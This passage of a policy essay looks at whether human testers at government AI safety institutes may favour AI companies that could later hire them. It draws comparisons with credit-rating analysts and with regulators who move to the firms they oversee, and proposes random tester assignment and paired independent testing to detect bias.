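Credit-rating analysts may be a better comparison for model testers than patent examiners are. They grade companies but cannot forbid them anything, and some later work for companies they have graded. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research finding that analysts gave higher ratings to their future employers, but only by about a tenth of the normal variation in ratings. In a related study, analysts who made such moves were also more accurate overall. Rating agencies have to keep investors' trust, a pressure that a government institute may not face. Even so, these results suggest that evaluators without legal power can still show favouritism, though their lack of power may keep it small.

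Companies also have less reason to hire from a body with no power over them. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms tend to appoint former regulators from the agencies that regulate them most, and that they appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more of these regulators after rules tightened substantially. If AI companies behave the same way, they will be more interested in staff from the EU's AI Office, which can enforce the AI Act, than in staff from the British institute. But an institute can be more important than its formal powers suggest. The American one is part of the Commerce Department, and if its findings came to matter more there than they did in the June decision on Anthropic's models, a friendly tester would become more valuable to AI companies.

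Publication affects which incentive is stronger. When a company's safety report credits the British institute with finding a flaw, other employers can see how good its testers are, which gives the testers a reason to keep looking. When the American institute stopped publishing its assessments, it removed much of that reward and made leniency harder to detect. But showing skill has its own risk, because a frightening result attracts more attention than a reassuring one, especially among colleagues who already expect catastrophe. Institutes could reduce this risk by also publishing tests that find nothing.

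An institute could also collect much better evidence than career histories provide. It could assign testers to models at random, record where each tester had worked, and later compare what testers found in the models of their past and future employers with what their colleagues found. Because there are far fewer models than patents, detecting a bias might take years unless it was large. Having two testers with different backgrounds examine the same model separately would provide a useful check much sooner.
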